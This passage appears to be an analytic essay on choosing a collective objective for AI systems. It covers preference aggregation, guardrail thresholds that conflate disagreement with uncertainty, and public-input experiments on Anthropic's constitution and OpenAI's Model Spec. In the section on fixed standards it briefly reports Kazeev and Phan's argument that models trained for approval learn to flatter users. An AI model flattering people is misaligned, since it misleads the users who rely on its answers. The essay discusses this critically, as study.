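Disagreements about facts complicate the weights further. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players with different beliefs and goals who build a machine together. He looks for policies that neither player could improve on without making the other worse off, where each player judges by her own beliefs. Such a policy shifts priority over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

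For example, suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of a flood this year, Ben thinks there is a 20% chance, and they start with equal weights. If the flood comes, Ana's weight rises to 80%, and if it doesn't, Ben's does. Both can agree to this in advance because each expects to end up with an average weight of 68%. Betting their influence on a flood may be a good bargain for two people who accept it, but it is a strange account of what they want as a group, since being wrong about the flood doesn't make Ben's interests matter less.

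Another approach applies voting rules to whole plans for what the machine should do in each situation. There are infinitely many such plans, so we can't count how many others each one beats. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures volumes in the space of possible plans instead. This makes it practical to use rules such as approval voting, but somebody still has to choose the rule.

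### When a share of people becomes a probability

One of these systems could easily misrepresent disagreement about harm as uncertainty. The following example is hypothetical and doesn't come from any of these papers.

Suppose an action is certain to lead to an outcome that 30% of people consider harmful and 70% don't. An engineer asks a large sample of people whether the outcome is harmful and trains a model on their answers. The model gives a 30% probability of harm, and the guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm is above a threshold C.

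| Threshold C | Result | Who could block an action of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Block | Any group of more than 800,000 people out of eight billion |
| 5% | Block | Any group larger than 5% |
| 50% | Allow | Only a majority |

Raising the threshold C from 5% to 50% replaces a minority veto with majority rule, though the engineer who raises it may think she is only accepting more risk. A limit of 0.01%, like the one in Dalrymple's example, makes sense for a fatal accident but would be absurd as a voting rule.

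Some reasonable rules don't correspond to any value of C. Under a *proportional veto*, for instance, a group can block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the population. Whether the group can block a particular action therefore depends on the other options available, but the guardrail evaluates each action separately.

The single number also hides what kind of problem the guardrail has found. Each of these actions would get a 3% probability of harm:

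- One has a 3% chance of causing an explosion, which everyone counts as harm.
- One has a 10% chance of leading to an outcome that 30% of people count as harm.
- One will certainly lead to a street festival, which 3% of people count as harm.

With C at 5%, the guardrail allows all three. With C at 1%, it blocks all three, including the festival.

Scientist AI's method of storing claims offers some protection because it distinguishes "30% of people say this is harmful" from "this is harmful". But the predictor must also estimate whether a claim is true whenever it explains why somebody made it, so its probability for "this is harmful" may depend on how many people say so. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims with a definite truth value, and say that the system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth. If H contains an undefined word like "harmful", the guardrail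 could still use the predictor's probability.

It would be safer to define H in factual terms, such as the death of more than a thousand people, and to record people's opinions separately. The model could then assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that 30% of people object to an outcome, and a person would have to decide what should follow from that.

### Why uncertainty and conflict need different treatment

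Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new chemical causes cancer. As trial results come in, the probability should move towards 0 or 100%. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues proves that, under idealised conditions, enough data will lead the system to the true theory. Now suppose that 30% of people object to a new motorway because they would rather keep the countryside. More data will only make the model more certain that the figure is 30%. (Asking people the same question twice can help to show which kind of 30% it is.)

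Delay also affects the two cases differently. Waiting for the trial could benefit everyone, because they will all want to avoid the chemical if it causes cancer, whereas delaying the motorway gives the objectors what they want for as long as the delay lasts.

The harms also fall on different people. If each of ten decisions has an independent 30% chance of harming everybody, each person can expect about three harms. If all ten decisions harm the same 30% of people, the average is still three per person, but those people suffer ten harms and everyone else suffers none. Caution and insurance are good responses to the first situation, while the second calls for compensation, a right to refuse, or different policies in different places.

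*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), which is about systems that adjust themselves while running, lists ethical uncertainty and conflicts among values as separate challenges. It proposes that the people affected negotiate their conflicts within fixed limits on safety and legal compliance. Separating what is negotiable from what is fixed seems sensible, although people can also disagree about the limits.

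### The case for merging them

The best argument for treating conflict as uncertainty is close to one of Harsanyi's ideas. Imagine somebody who doesn't yet know who she will be and has an equal chance of being anyone. For her, an outcome that 30% of people count as harm has a 30% chance of being one she will count as harm. The arithmetic supports her. A system that maximises

0.3 × (the objectors' utility) + 0.7 × (everyone else's utility)

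makes the same choices whether 0.3 is the objectors' share of the population or the probability that their utility function is the right one.

Designers often can't tell whether people disagree because some are mistaken or because they want different things, and a single scale also has the practical advantage of letting them act without knowing. If an action is irreversible, strong objections from 30% of people are a good reason to pause in either case.

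This is a serious argument for giving everyone's interests equal weight, but it doesn't justify the guardrail in the example. Someone who could turn out to be anyone would want to know how badly the outcome would affect her. A 30% chance of annoyance and a 30% chance of death both give a 30% probability of H if the model counts each as harm, but she would hardly treat them alike. Her reasoning supports adding up utilities, which requires a common unit. Assuming that she has an equal chance of being each person is itself a judgement about fairness.

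Even if there is a fact about what counts as harm, so that people's opinions are evidence about it, the share of people who call an outcome harmful is not the probability that it is harmful. Suppose 30 of 100 people call an outcome harmful and 70 call it harmless. Under Condorcet's assumptions, if each person is right 60% of the time, the odds are about 11 million to 1 that the outcome is harmless. Shared mistakes would make those odds much less extreme, but there is no general reason for the probability of harm to come out at 30%.

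## Deciding who fixes the rule

Somebody has to define harm, set the threshold and choose the voting rule. For today's AI models, that is mostly the staff of the companies that make them. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Both companies have asked outsiders for their views but still decided much themselves.

### What the companies asked

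*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about the Model Spec. The largest exercise is a set of interviews with Claude's users, which Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page dates to March 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
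|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults who had heard of generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Nearly 81,000 Claude users |
| Task | Vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest new ones | Rank four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Describe how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear |
| Method of combining answers | Multiply the agreement rates of two opinion groups | Compare people's rankings with those of an AI model applying the Spec | Qualitative study |
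| Result | A test model trained on the public's rules | Some changes to the Model Spec | Published findings |

In the 2023 experiment, participants agreed or disagreed with one another's statements on a website called Polis, and an algorithm sorted them into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

(share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

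They kept the statements that scored above 0.723. This rule protects smaller groups. Suppose there are two groups, one with 800 members and one with 200. If everyone in the large group and 70% of the small group accept a statement, it has 94% support overall but scores 0.70 and misses the cut-off. A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74 and passes. Scores also tend to fall as the number of groups grows. A statement that 88% of every group accepts scores 0.77 with two groups and 0.68 with three.

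The researchers made many other decisions. They wrote the 21 statements that the first participants saw, and they moderated 1,127 submissions down to 275. For example, they left out "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They acknowledge that no "true" threshold existed.

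About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, though the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories tested. However, its answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions slightly less well across the political spectrum, which Huang and colleagues think is because it declined to answer more often. Someone who wants a model to reflect the public therefore has to decide whether it should follow the rules people choose or give the answers they would give.

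The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

OpenAI's participants ranked replies rather than vote on the text of the Model Spec. An AI model read the Spec and ranked the same replies, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In one part of the study, another model proposed changes to the text, and OpenAI selected those that brought the first model's rankings closer to the participants'. If one counts agreement pair by pair, this follows the same principle as the Kemeny rule, but considers only rankings that some wording of the Spec would produce.

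The 80% may overstate how well the Spec itself matches people's views. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec.

OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, deferring others and rejecting the rest. They also considered risks that people judging single replies had little reason to think about, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI says it was less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, and that such an automated process may not be legitimate enough.

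In 2026 both companies kept control of the documents. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the text as the company's own vision for Claude, although people outside the company contributed to it. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the interviews with users reached 159 countries, but they covered only people who already used Claude, and the questions were about their hopes and fears. The answers can inform whoever writes Claude's rules, but they aren't votes on those rules.

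Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). When the company reorganised the Spec around five values in October, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported the same division of authority, in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model subject to both OpenAI and the developers.

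OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. It also rejects the idea that a clever enough model could work out the right ethical rules: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". This is close to the view that people must choose a collective objective rather than infer one. But OpenAI still chooses the hard limits and default behaviour for everyone who uses its models.

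### Choosing a rule needs a rule

The public could choose the aggregation rule instead, but they would need a rule for counting their votes. Prasad, whom Baum cites, calls this the "democratic imposition problem," since a procedure meant to be democratic has to start with values that somebody imposed.

When the 55 people voted on the five rules, judging each by the policy it would choose, each rule won when it was used to count the votes. A ballot with only two rules avoids this problem, because all five rules then reduce to a majority vote. A vote between plurality and Borda is a vote between policies A and D, so Borda wins by 37 to 18. A vote between Borda and Copeland is a vote between D and E, so Copeland wins by 28 to 27. The result therefore depends on who chooses the two rules on the ballot.

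Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose using the votes themselves to choose. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups, and count the pairs of options on which the two resulting rankings disagree. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half a disagreement.
3. Choose the rule with the least disagreement, averaged over all the ways of splitting the voters.

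The idea comes partly from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two panels judge the same papers, and the panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted ones. Many people took this as a sign that the decisions were arbitrary. A voting rule seems arbitrary in the same way if its result depends heavily on who happened to vote.

For the 55 people, Borda does better than plurality by this method. If we split them at random into two groups, the groups' plurality rankings disagree on about 3.5 of the ten pairs on average, while their Borda rankings disagree on about 2. This is a useful argument against plurality because it doesn't depend on whether one likes A.

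But if we need only a winner, we can compare the two groups' winners instead of their full rankings. Under plurality, A wins outright in both groups about 54% of the time. Under Borda, the groups have the same outright winner only about 8% of the time. D leads E by two points overall, so when one group puts D well ahead, the other must put E ahead. The method now selects plurality, and the chosen policy changes from D to A, which 37 of the 55 people like least.

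Berker and colleagues allow for different measures of disagreement, so somebody has to choose one. Somebody also has to list the candidate rules. A rule that always ranked policies alphabetically would be perfectly consistent, so they consider only "acceptable" rules, such as those that treat all options and all voters alike. They also prove that their method lacks two desirable properties, and that no method could have either one together with the properties theirs has.

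The method works well when there is a correct answer to find. In experiments on votes simulated with a known noise model, it picked the maximum likelihood rule when possible. It is also useful when the voters are a small sample of the public, like the people who rate a chatbot's outputs. The argument for it is weaker if a world model already accurately represents everybody's preferences, because then no other sample could have given a different answer.

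### What could make the choice legitimate

Even if no argument can show that one rule is correct, people might have good reasons to accept somebody's decision. In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Penn argue that theorems like Arrow's make trade-offs between reasonable goals unavoidable, so a legitimate government has to explain the trade-offs it makes. In their theory, some choice can always be explained this way, but not every choice can. For example, someone who has announced that she will compare policies head to head can justify E to the 55 people, but she can't justify A, which loses every comparison.

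An official might pick a policy first and look for a principle afterwards, which would be easy with D and E. Publishing the principle in advance makes this harder, because she then has to apply it even when she dislikes the result. OpenAI similarly argues that published rules constrain change, because any change has to be explicit. That seems right, but a company that interprets and amends its own rules is much less constrained than a government whose decisions a court can overturn.

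**Standards for particular roles.** In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that instead of aggregating preferences, we have each AI system follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. They also distinguish what people want, all things considered, from what people think a particular standard requires. A patient may want a medical assistant to tell him he is fine but think it ought to tell him the truth. People who disagree about policy may therefore find it easier to agree on how a policy adviser should behave. The 55 people, for example, could all insist that an adviser describe D and E accurately.

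Kazeev and Phan object that the procedure may endorse bad values if the negotiators hold them. Where bribery is normal, for example, officials and businesses might agree that an assistant should help arrange bribes. One could reply that everyone who suffers from corruption also has a stake and could refuse, but this works only if those people take part and can block a deal. Somebody would therefore have to decide who has a stake and what happens if the talks fail.

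Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many AI systems to serve different ends, so no system would need humanity's objective. This arrangement works for questions that people can answer separately. For example, Ana can have a blunt assistant and Ben a polite one. But Ana and Ben share a climate, and having separate assistants doesn't determine how much each of them should pay to protect it.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are pluralists who take this problem seriously. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), they point out that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm when the operator's goals conflict with other people's. They propose redesigning institutions along with AI systems, and giving both a fuller account of what people value. For example, a ranking of preferences can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse,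 but it leaves out their reasons. The first group wants to protect the search for truth, and the second wants to protect people's dignity. Knowing this might help them find a policy that both accept. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical.

Parliaments, courts and treaties already settle shared questions one at a time, without a complete ranking of outcomes. This simpler approach is probably the most practical alternative to a collective objective. But separate decisions can conflict, and resolving the conflicts can be slow. Governments took almost two decades to reconcile the ozone and climate treaties.

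**Fixed standards.** Kazeev and Phan would rely less on public preference. They argue that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, so models trained for approval learn to flatter. A system that met their minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would refuse whenever it couldn't help without violating them. Developers would measure accuracy with forecasting scores, for example, instead of asking users whether they liked an answer.

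Somebody also has to decide how strictly to apply these standards. Kazeev and Phan accept some compromise for commercial reasons. They would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch, because users would abandon an assistant that lectured them about it, but they would not let it fabricate a testimonial. They argue that only the strictness is a compromise, because facts and institutional benchmarks determine the direction of the standards.

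Their case is strongest for accuracy and honesty, which the other approaches also need. A vote or a negotiation means little if the AI system advising the participants misleads them. But fixed standards can't replace a collective objective. Where people disagree about the goal itself, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off between values, so accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would give a system no reason to prefer D to E.

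### Changing the answer by changing the inputs

People have an incentive to influence any objective that a powerful AI system will act on, and the best-studied way to do it is to misreport their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may submit any ranking, then either one person always gets her way or somebody can sometimes get a result she prefers by lying.

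The theorem doesn't apply if we can rule out some preferences in advance, as we can when preferences are single-peaked. Ben, Carla and Ana have such preferences, and want everyone to give up 1%, 2% and 9% of their income, respectively, to reduce the risk of extinction. If the rule averages their answers, the result is 4%, but Ana can raise it to 9% by saying 24%. If the rule takes the middle answer, the result is 2%, and none of the three can gain by lying. That is a good reason to choose the middle answer, but it isn't evidence about which rule better expresses what the three of them want.

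Predicting people's preferences instead of asking for them offers no protection against someone who changes the preferences themselves, or the population. Baum counts as manipulation any action that shifts society's aggregate values in the actor's favour, and separates what people can do while designing a system from what they can do once it is running:

| | While designing the system | Once it is running |
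|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| What they want | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How to combine their views | Gerrymander | – |

The 18 people who favour A currently lose every head-to-head contest by 37 to 18. If they converted ten of the others, they would win every contest by 28 to 27. The ten would sincerely prefer A whether they had been persuaded by a good argument or a campaign of lies, and a perfect predictor would report their new preferences correctly in both cases. If the 18 were promised that a system would follow the majority, they would also have a stronger reason to try to convert others.

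Not every such change is bad. Baum's definition includes teaching ethics, which he thinks is arguably good. Designers therefore need a standard for separating good influences from bad ones, and he argues that they can't derive it from society's aggregate values, because those are what the influence changes. Someone who believes there is a hidden fact about humanity's objective might use people's values from before the interference. They would then have to choose a cutoff date, and an early one would also discard changes of mind that people had good reasons for.

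AI companies are in an unusually good position to influence the answers, even unintentionally. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received. A company whose chatbot advises millions of people may also have helped form the opinions it later surveys. Both the 2023 and the 2025 studies published the answers, which is a partial safeguard. Outsiders can use the 2023 data to see which of the public's rules would have survived a different cut-off or a simple majority vote, but not how people would have voted on the statements that the moderators removed.
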